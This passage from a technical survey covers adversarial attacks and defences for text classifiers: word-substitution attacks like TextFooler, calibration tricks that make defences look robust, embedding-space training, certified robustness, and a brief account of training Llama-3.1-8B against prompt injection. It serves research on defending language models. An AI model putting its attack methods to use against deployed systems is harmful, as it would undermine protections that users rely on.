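Those results depend on the attack's search working properly. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show how easily that search can fail. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into confidences. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the conversion changes the confidences but never the predicted label. Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 2 points and a word substitution cuts the lead to 1. With T at 1, confidence in "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop the attack can use to guide its search. With T at 0.1, confidence stays above 0.9999, so the attack can barely distinguish useful substitutions from useless ones.

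Raina and colleagues did this to DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes. Its accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although its prediction for every text was unchanged. When the attacker rescaled the scores to sensible confidences before searching, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. Some training methods produce the same overconfidence by accident. The accuracy of one such method fell from 56.5% to 18.4% with this correction.

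Plain offline augmentation passed the check. Training on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, raised accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, and under TextFooler from 17.8% to 22.4%. The gains are real but, again, mostly limited to the attack used in training.

Raina and colleagues did not check AMDA or DSRM. Both could change a model's confidence, and AMDA's blended labels explicitly train a model to be less certain. One of Si and colleagues' results also looks suspicious. Mixing all the word vectors, without adversarial examples, raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 24.2% to 43.2% but lowered it under TextFooler from 1.6% to zero. One possible reason is that the mixing disrupted the attacks' search, and repeating the attacks on rescaled scores would show whether it did.

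The same work led to a defence that takes very little computation and needs no attacks during training. It divides the model's scores by 200 during training, which forces the model to learn scores that are further apart. After the correction for overconfidence, this raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by one point. Against these two attacks, it did at least as well as training on DeepWordBug's misspellings.

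### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Iron Sharpens Iron* runs the attack while training its detector for machine-written text, but removes unnecessary substitutions from each example. After a greedy search succeeds, the method restores the original words one at a time and keeps every restoration that leaves the detector fooled. This should also reduce the risk of changing the text's meaning. If an attack fails, the detector trains on the most heavily altered version of the text, whereas A2T would skip the example.

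*SecPO (2026)* deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model processes. It tested a low-compute inner search that altered word vectors instead of words, but none of three variants improved on training with fixed text attacks. The remaining experiments therefore used real text. To measure progress, it ran a new search of up to 240 attempts against successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B during training. After step 30, the search rarely found an injection that worked.

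The choice of attack still matters, however often adversarial examples are regenerated. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models (2026)* covers models that rank search results or score a language model's answers. Training against attacks that swap individual words or tokens did not reliably protect these models from inserted content. Training on inserted content did, but it usually carried over less well to word-level attacks. Regenerating examples also doesn't add new source texts, so an attack run throughout training on 20,000 reviews still produces only variations on those reviews. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs (2026)* argues that research has concentrated on the inner search for adversarial examples and neglected the difference between a finite training set and the full range of inputs a model will meet.

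## Perturbing word vectors and bounding all substitutions

Offline, per-epoch and online training all search for words that fool the model, and the search takes most of the computing time. Embedding-space training avoids this search because a vector, unlike a word, can change by any amount. It shifts a text's word vectors in the direction that raises the loss and trains the model on the shifted vectors, without producing an altered text.

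### A small step that ends at no word

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this idea from images to text. They join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector s and shift it by

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \theta)$$

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the probability of the correct label y, so the minus sign makes the shift lower it. Dividing by the length of g and multiplying by ε gives every shift the length ε. Suppose a text is a single word with the vector (1.0, 2.0), the gradient is (0.6, −0.8) and ε is 0.5. The gradient has length 1, so the shift is (−0.3, 0.4). The model trains on both the original vector and (0.7, 2.4), with the same label.

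This takes about one extra forward and backward pass per text, whereas TextFooler averaged 488 queries per IMDB review when Li and colleagues ran it against an ordinary BERT. Training could make a shift of fixed length insignificant by lengthening all the word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the vectors to a fixed average size.

The shifts are small compared with the distances between words. On IMDB, the word vectors had 256 components, so a typical one is about 16 units long after rescaling. An ε of 5 worked well, which moves each word by about 0.3 units if the shift is spread evenly over the 239 words of an average review. In the models without adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was roughly 11 units away, estimated from the angle between the two vectors. Even if the whole shift fell on "great", its vector would move less than halfway to that neighbour.

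Miyato and colleagues intended the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to serve as a defence, because an attacker can only submit words and the shifted vectors don't correspond to any. It reduced the error of an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random shifts reduced it only to 7.20%, because with so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

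The training also rearranged the word vectors. "Bad" fell from third-nearest neighbour of "good" to nineteenth. The model is trained so that a small shift in the word vectors does not reverse its classification of a review, which favours moving the two words apart.

### Several steps for less than the usual price

A single step relies on the loss rising in a straight line. Taking several small steps, and recomputing the gradient after each, finds worse points. This is the image method of Mądry and colleagues, usually called projected gradient descent or PGD. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, made it cheaper for language models:

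1. Start from a small random shift of the word vectors.
2. Compute the loss. One backward pass gives both the gradient for the shift and the gradient for the model's parameters, and FreeLB keeps the second.
3. Move the shift one step uphill. If it is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, average the stored parameter gradients and take one learning step.

Ordinary PGD discards the parameter gradients computed during its search, so it needs another pass to train the model. FreeLB uses the parameter gradients from all K passes, so each update is based on K versions of the batch. It still takes about K times as long as ordinary training, an overhead that Zhu and colleagues call significant.

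They again aimed to improve ordinary accuracy. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They did not run any word-substitution attacks, but argued that their adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can move vectors in ways no edit can. This argument overlooks the limit on how far the adversary can move the vectors. The small region it can search around the original vectors includes points that no text can produce, but excludes the vectors of the substitute words.

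### Better reading without any distractors

Embedding-space training also helps somewhat against distractors, even though they add a whole sentence and so differ from a small shift even more than synonyms do. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) applied single-step shifts to BERT-large on SQuAD, and also used the unanswerable questions from a later version of SQuAD as unlabelled data. F1 rose from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary passages.

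Yang and colleagues credit most of the AddSent gain to better reading in general. By their calculation, the training closed 13.2% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary passages but only 6.4% on AddSent. In a separate test on the later version of SQuAD, the training helped most where rare words were most common, raising F1 by 2.2 points there, compared with 0.9 where they were least common. Rare words' vectors get little training, and the shifts may partly make up for that.

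The same group then adapted the method to reading comprehension in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021). The standard method shifts each occurrence of a word separately, even if a word like "rock" occurs many times in a SQuAD passage about geology. Their method, PQAT, keeps two extra tables of shifts during training, one for words in passages and one for words in questions. Every "rock" in the passage therefore gets the same shift, and "rock" in the question gets a different one. The tables are not needed after training.

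| RoBERTa-base, F1 | Ordinary passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Standard embedding-space training | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| PQAT | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

By the measure used in 2019, PQAT closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent and 9% on ordinary passages, so here the model gained a little robustness beyond its better reading. This may be because the shifts make a word's vector in the question differ from its vector in the passage, which makes exact matching less reliable. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

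A gain of 5 points is small next to the 30 that BERT-base gained from AddSentDiverse in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But the model never trained on distractors, so none of the 5 points can come from recognising them. The 5-point gain is about the size of the gain that remained in the two AddSentMod experiments, where the distractors no longer had their usual position or fake answers.

### Mixing synonyms

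A defence against word substitution needs a region that contains the substitutes' vectors. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) compare three shapes for this region. A ball around the original word's vector misses some synonyms unless it is large, and a large ball also contains much besides the synonyms. A box just big enough to hold all the synonyms has corners that contain no words. The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the synonyms' vectors, is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all.

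Their method, ASCC, searches the hull by adjusting the weights, much as Liu and colleagues did to find misleading word strings for reading models. It computes the weight of the j-th synonym from a number $\hat w_j$ that can take any value:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\hat w_j}}{\sum_k e^{\hat w_k}}$$

The exponentials keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, so ordinary gradient steps work.

Most points in the hull are blends that don't correspond to any word. ASCC discourages them by subtracting a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$. Two synonyms weighted equally have an entropy of 0.69, while weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20, so the penalty steers the search toward points close to one actual word. Under PWWS attacks, a small network trained on IMDB scored 75.7% with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

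Dong and colleagues tested LSTMs on IMDB with attacks that used the same synonym list as the training.

| LSTM on IMDB, accuracy | Ordinary reviews | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

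Much of the robustness lies in the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. Presumably ASCC had moved synonyms so close together that swapping them hardly changed the network's input.

A related method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), starts its search from a random mixture of synonyms. The mixture's weights are positive, add up to 1, and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. When classifying a text, DNE also averages the model's scores over several randomly altered copies. Dong and colleagues object that its search does not keep the mixture close to a real word.

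### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Researchers usually choose their own attacks and limits when testing defences, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven methods and attacked each model under common rules. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News or 10% on IMDB. The altered text had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and the number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words. Li and colleagues gave methods that need a synonym list a different one from the attacker's.

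The table shows accuracy on ordinary texts and under fresh attacks on 1,000 test texts, sorted by accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are other forms of embedding-space training. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's scores over randomly altered copies of a text.

| Training | AG News | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
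| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
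| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| Stored adversarial examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| AMDA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| Original data only | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |

The winner, FreeLB++, is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB. It removes the limit on the length of the shift and takes more steps. On AG News, about 30 steps gave the best results under attack. FreeLB++ leads in three of the four attack columns here, and under a third attack, TextBugger, on both datasets. In the remaining column, BERT-Attack on AG News, six other methods beat it, including plain FreeLB.

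The lead owes more to the size of the shifts than to FreeLB itself. Li and colleagues varied the limit ε for both FreeLB and PGD on AG News:

| Limit on the shift | PGD, ordinary texts | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, ordinary texts | FreeLB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1, or no limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

Removing the limit would move plain PGD from next to last place to second under TextFooler on AG News. Earlier researchers chose small shifts because these gave the best ordinary accuracy, but such shifts leave a word's vector far from that of any other word. Larger shifts cover more of the region where substitutes lie. They also lose much of the method's speed advantage, since training with 30 steps takes about 30 times as long as ordinary training.

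ASCC and DNE do worse when the attacker's synonym list differs from the defender's. When Li and colleagues gave the defences the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. The two lists were already fairly similar, since about 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's, which covered 73% of those words' synonyms.

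SAFER can combine its predictions for the altered copies of a text by averaging their scores or by counting one vote per copy. Li and colleagues found that switching from averaging to voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. The same change raised the accuracy of a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words from 21.5%, barely better than no defence, to 68.6%. They attribute the gains to near-unanimous votes, which hamper the attack's search just as overconfidence does, and advise against using votes to show that a defence works.

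### Recalibrating the model before attacking it

Training can hamper the search in the same way without any voting. Raina and colleagues' main example is DDi-AT, a scheme for choosing better learning steps that had looked promising for images. On Rotten Tomatoes, a model trained with it had an average confidence of 99.97% in its predictions, and 99.91% even on adversarial examples, compared with 97.1% and 86.0% for ordinary DeBERTa.

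Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the scheme's practice of dividing each gradient by its length before the learning step. This likely causes overconfidence because gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, and without that shrinkage, training keeps pushing the scores apart long after the model has the right answers. The researchers then added the same normalization to other kinds of training.

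Their basic test has three steps:

1. Take ordinary labelled texts and find the temperature T, the number that divides the model's scores, at which its confidences best match how often it is right.
2. Run the attack on the model with its scores divided by T.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original, unscaled model and count its errors.

The last column of the table adds their remedy, training with the scores divided by 200.

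| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under TextFooler | Attacked as it is | Attacked after recalibration | Trained at T = 200, then recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 26.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 | – |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 24.6 |
| ASCC, normalised gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 | 27.4 |

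The second row involves no adversarial training, yet without recalibration it would look like a strong defence. The last column suggests that the temperature accounts for nearly all of the real gain in robustness. At T = 200, models trained with PGD, ASCC or FreeLB (25.2%) do about as well as ordinarily trained models, within the variation between runs.

A developer can tune the temperature in the T = 200 remedy with one attack and expect the benefit to carry over to others, because robustness peaked at about the same training temperature for all four attacks tested.

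Fitting T on ordinary texts works less well when a model has too little confidence. Raina and colleagues scaled down one model's scores until its confidence in every prediction was about 50.00007%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug, the attack that misspells words, was 32.2%, compared with 20.1% before scaling. The basic test lowered the 32.2% only to 31.5%. A slower test, which runs the attack at different temperatures and keeps the most damaging one, lowered it to 22.0%. Reusing adversarial examples made against the ordinary model could not replace either test, because they did less damage to DDi-AT than a recalibrated attack did.

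Without normalised gradients, PGD and ASCC were hardly more confident than ordinary training, so the finding does not discredit embedding-space training as such. But the results were modest. Under TextFooler, PGD scored 19.9%, FreeLB 19.5% and ASCC 15.1%, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training. FreeLB++ was not tested, and Li and colleagues did not recalibrate their models, so its lead still needs this check. Its weaker result under BERT-Attack on AG News is another reason to do it.

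### Proving that no substitution works

Even when a well-calibrated attack fails, a better one might succeed. Certified robustness rules this out for a given set of substitutions by proving that none of them changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Accuracy under the strongest permitted attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under any one permitted attack.

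Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, also in 2019, used interval bound propagation to prove that no combination of allowed word substitutions could change a model's prediction on a given input. The method draws a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes and calculates a limit on how far the model's output could move if each word's vector could be anywhere in its box.

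For example, suppose a classifier represents each word as a vector with two components. It adds up the first components of all the words, subtracts the second components, and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero. The text is "great film", and the attacker can replace "great" with "superb" or "fine", and "film" with "movie".

| Word | Vector | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
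| great | (3, 1) | 2 |
| superb | (4, 3) | 1 |
| fine | (2, 1) | 1 |
| film | (1, 0) | 1 |
| movie | (2, 1) | 1 |

The original text scores 3. The box for the first word runs from 2 to 4 in the first component and from 1 to 3 in the second, so its lowest possible contribution is 2 − 3 = −1. For the second word, the lowest is 1 − 1 = 0. The total could therefore be as low as −1, so the method can't certify the text.

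In fact the text is safe, because the worst of the six possible versions scores 2. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses the corner (2, 3), which combines the first component of "fine" with the second component of "superb" and is not the vector of any word. In this small case one could check the words one by one, but in a network with several layers the words interact and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

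Interval bound propagation therefore carries the boxes through the network a layer at a time. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

$$l' = W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. This costs little more than two ordinary passes, whatever the number of combinations. But each layer adds slack of its own, and by the end of a deep network the bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

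To fix this, the trainer computes the loss from the bound, as if the model had scored −1, which pushes the model towards vectors with tighter boxes. If "superb" moved to (3, 1.5), the first word's lowest contribution would rise to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The lowest total would also be 0.5, so the text would be certified.

Every corner of ASCC's hull is an actual word, and this classifier's worst point is always at a corner, so ASCC would give the correct minimum of 2. In a deeper network, however, ASCC searches the hull for the worst point but can't show that it has found it, so it doesn't prove that the model is robust to every substitution.

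Training on bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered text. When Dong and colleagues trained models with Jia and colleagues' method, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 88.5% to 76.8% for an LSTM and from 87.2% to 81.0% for a convolutional network, which reads short runs of words. The convolutional network scored 69.5% under the PWWS attack, so its certified accuracy on those reviews, for the whole list of substitutes, is at most 69.5%.

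A cruder approach is to have the model treat all words linked by synonymy as the same word. No synonym substitution can then change its answer, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues report 71.3% for both on IMDB. The loss in accuracy is large because chains of near-synonyms join words that mean quite different things.

### Certificates from random copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whereas interval bounds depend on the details of the network. SAFER, a 2020 smoothing method, makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in them with synonyms, and bases its prediction on how the model classifies the copies. An attacker who changes one word changes only some of the copies, which limits the effect on the prediction.

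Suppose each word has five equally likely replacements, and the attacker's substitute shares four of its five with the original word. The copies come from distributions that overlap by 4/5, so the share of "positive" votes can change by at most 20 points. If 80% of the votes were positive, at least 60% still are, and the answer is proven safe. With two such substitutions, the overlap is (4/5)² = 0.64. The positive share could fall by 36 points to 44%, which is less than a majority, so the proof fails.

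Classifying many copies of a text adds computing time to every prediction. Li and colleagues used 100 copies per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. A sample of 16 would be too small for most proofs, because the true share of votes has to be estimated. If the model labels 13 of 16 copies "positive", the true share could be as low as 54%, at 95% confidence.

RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them, so its proof covers any replacement and needs no synonym list. An average AG News text has 44 words. If each copy shows four of them, three changed words are all hidden in about 75% of copies, so the share of votes can move by at most 25 points. If each copy shows 42 words, a single changed word appears in 95% of copies, and almost nothing can be certified. Useful certificates therefore require hiding most of the text. In Li and colleagues' tests, BERT's ordinary accuracy on AG News fell from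 94.5% with 5% of the words hidden to 91.7% with 90% hidden.

The other certificates hold only for substitutes on the defender's list, so they don't cover an attacker who uses other words. A longer list covers more attacks, but it also forces the model to keep the same label when more words are swapped for ones that aren't synonyms. If the list includes "good" and "bad" as substitutes for each other, a certificate for a review whose sentiment depends on one of them proves that the model gives the review the same label with either word.

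Newer certificates from 2025 instead use edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance covers misspellings and needs no dictionary, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five.

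## What adversarial training does to accuracy on ordinary text

Training on interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by 6 to 12 points. Training on altered texts usually lowers it much less. Wang and Bansal's reading model lost about one point and regained nearly all of it when synonyms and antonyms were marked, while RoBERTa lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points on AdvRACE's ordinary questions. Yoo and Qi argue that A2T makes models more accurate on ordinary text because it acts as a regulariser, keeping them from fitting chance patterns in their training data.

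### A2T's small gains and A2T-MLM's losses

Yoo and Qi tested each model on unaltered texts from the dataset it was trained on and from a related one. MNLI, in the last row, has the same three labels as SNLI but takes its sentences from more varied sources.

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
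| IMDB → IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 95.26 | 95.57 | 94.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 87.52 | 88.03 | 86.49 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 97.26 | 97.45 | 96.84 |
| SNLI → SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 91.56 | 91.16 | 88.56 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 |
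| Yelp → IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 |

On average over eight cases, A2T changed accuracy on related datasets by only 0.01 points. Accuracy rose in six of the cases, which Yoo and Qi count in A2T's favour, but BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost 2.15 points on Yelp, more than twice the largest gain.

On the models' own datasets, A2T also gave higher accuracy in six of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 0.19 points. BERT's gain of 0.52 points on IMDB amounts to 130 of 25,000 reviews, probably too many to be explained by the choice of test reviews. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Yoo and Qi trained each model three times and report only the averages. With three runs each, a t-test would find a 0.52-point difference significant only if the standard deviation between runs was below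 about 0.23 points. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT's gain amounts to two of the 1,000 test sentences and RoBERTa's to five.

A2T raised accuracy in six of eight comparisons, but if it had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, at least six would favour it 14% of the time. Its regularising effect is therefore unproven, though the figures suggest that it reduces accuracy on sentiment tasks little, if at all. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time, and its average loss was 1.3 points, so the harm is almost certainly real.

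Ivgi and Berant have better evidence of a gain. Their online training with BFF raised accuracy on ordinary BoolQ questions by two points, but adding random synonym substitutions, with no attack, raised it by 1.0 to 1.6 points. At least half of the improvement therefore came from more varied text. On SST-2, none of their methods that swap actual words beat ordinary training.

### When the copied label is wrong

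A2T and A2T-MLM differ only in the substitutes they allow, so the substitutes must cause the difference in accuracy. If BERT's proposals often change the meaning of a text, as Yoo and Qi suspect, A2T-MLM trains the model on wrong labels. Ivgi and Berant found the same problem in TextFooler, which replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in text praising a character study. The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) describes this as a general risk for programs that assume similar inputs have the same label.

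Suppose there are n original texts and γn adversarial ones, and a share q of the adversarial ones has the wrong label. The share of wrong labels in the whole training set is

$$\frac{\gamma q\,n}{n + \gamma n} = \frac{\gamma q}{1+\gamma}$$

If there is one adversarial example for every five originals (γ = 0.2) and half of the adversarial examples are mislabeled (q = 0.5), they make 0.1/1.2, or 8.3%, of the training labels wrong. For IMDB, that would mean 2,000 wrong labels among 24,000 texts. With one adversarial example for every original, the share would be 25%.

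A q of 0.5 is plausible for loose attacks on sentiment classifiers but probably high. It matches Asthana and colleagues' figure for sentiment texts, which counted every neutral verdict as a lost label. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96 to 99% of attacks change the meaning, but this is not an estimate of q, because a text can change meaning and keep its label. Replacing "superb" with "decent", for example, leaves a review positive.

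Attacks also select for texts with wrong labels. Suppose a program alters 1,000 reviews and keeps their original labels, but the correct label changes for 100 of them. A classifier that is right on 90% of the altered reviews will disagree with the original label on 90 of those 100, because it is right, and on 90 of the other 900, because it is wrong. All 180 count as successful attacks, and half of them have wrong labels, compared with a tenth of all the altered reviews. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the share rises to 95 of 140, or 68%. A real attack tries many versions of each text, so the numbers would differ, but the share should still be larger for a better classifier.

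Labelling errors from an attack are more systematic than random errors, which the correct labels would mostly outweigh. This is because the attack keeps inserting whichever words change the classifier's output. Many of these words are rare in the training data, so a few dozen mislabelled examples could outnumber all the other examples that contain such a word.

Most of the results fit this explanation. Changing one noun in an SNLI pair can change the correct label, and A2T's only two losses in accuracy and A2T-MLM's two largest were on SNLI. Ivgi and Berant used much stricter substitutions, which lowered people's accuracy by only 2 to 6 points. If those drops roughly measure q, only 1 to 3% of the labels were wrong, even with altered texts making up half of every batch. Their models' accuracy on ordinary text held steady or rose.

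RoBERTa's results fit this explanation less well. RoBERTa is the better classifier, so A2T-MLM should have given it more wrong labels than it gave BERT, yet RoBERTa lost less accuracy than BERT on all three sentiment datasets. It may tolerate wrong labels better.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Wrong labels can't be the whole story for images, where adversarial training lowers accuracy although the alterations are too small to change what a picture shows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the loss with a simple model of data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

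- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is tiny.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to 0.1%.

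No amount of data solves this, because a positive example under attack, with its strong feature intact, looks exactly like an ordinary negative example whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Examples with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of ordinary data, and examples with an intact one make up 95% of attacked data, so each point of ordinary accuracy the classifier gives up can add at most 19 points under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary data is at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both.

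Text has many weak features, since many words are slightly more common in favourable reviews than in hostile ones. But the theorem also requires an attacker who can shift all of them, and A2T may change only a tenth of the words in a long review. If the attacker in the example could shift only 1,000 of the 10,000 weak features, the average across all 10,000 would fall from 0.03 to 0.024, and the weak features alone would still give 99.2% accuracy. This understates the danger, because a word substitution can be a much larger change than 0.06, but the limit on changed words still leaves much of the evidence unchanged.

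A model robust to synonym swaps has to give up only the information that the choice of synonym carries about the label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives a bound of this kind, in which the loss depends on how much the fragile features contribute to ordinary accuracy. The choice between "film" and "movie" probably adds little information about a reviewer's verdict once the rest of the review is known. A loose list of substitutes that lets "good" become "bad" should reduce accuracy more, because that choice reveals a great deal about the verdict. This is a second possible explanation, besides wrong labels, for A2T-MLM's loss of accuracy, and Yoo and Qi's experiment can't distinguish between the two.

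Adversarial training reduces accuracy much more on images than on text. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs fell from 92.2% to 86.5%. Making half of each batch ordinary photographs raised it only to 88.3%, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. Mixing in original data, as A2T does, therefore doesn't by itself explain why A2T reduces accuracy so little.

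### Correct labels that still do harm

Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off exists because no classifier in their example is both accurate and robust. People, however, are nearly both when words are replaced with close synonyms. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that too little data can cause adversarial training to lower accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every added label is correct.

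The simplest example is a linear model with two features, A and B, whose true weights are 1 and 0. The original training data contain neither feature, so any weights for A and B fit, and training sets both to 0 because it favors the smallest weights. When one example containing both features is added, with its correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the weight for A closer to its true value but makes the weight for B, which was correct, wrong.

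Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the average squares of the two features in ordinary data. If the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error changes as follows:

$$\lambda_A \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac14\lambda_A + \tfrac14\lambda_B$$

The error rises whenever $\lambda_B$ is more than three times $\lambda_A$. If $\lambda_A$ is 1 and $\lambda_B$ is 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. Something similar could happen in text if a model divided the weight for a label between a rare substitute and the common words around it.

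Raghunathan and colleagues name synonym replacement as a case their theory covers, but its assumptions hold only partly for text:

- The theory requires correct labels. Ivgi and Berant's substitutions come close to this, but loose attacks don't.
- It requires a model flexible enough to fit the data in many ways. BERT has over 100 million parameters and trains on as few as 8,500 sentences, so this holds.
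- It assumes that the model prefers the smallest weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead, and pretraining has already taught BERT a good deal about which words are alike. This may be why correctly labelled substitutions did so little harm in Ivgi and Berant's experiments.

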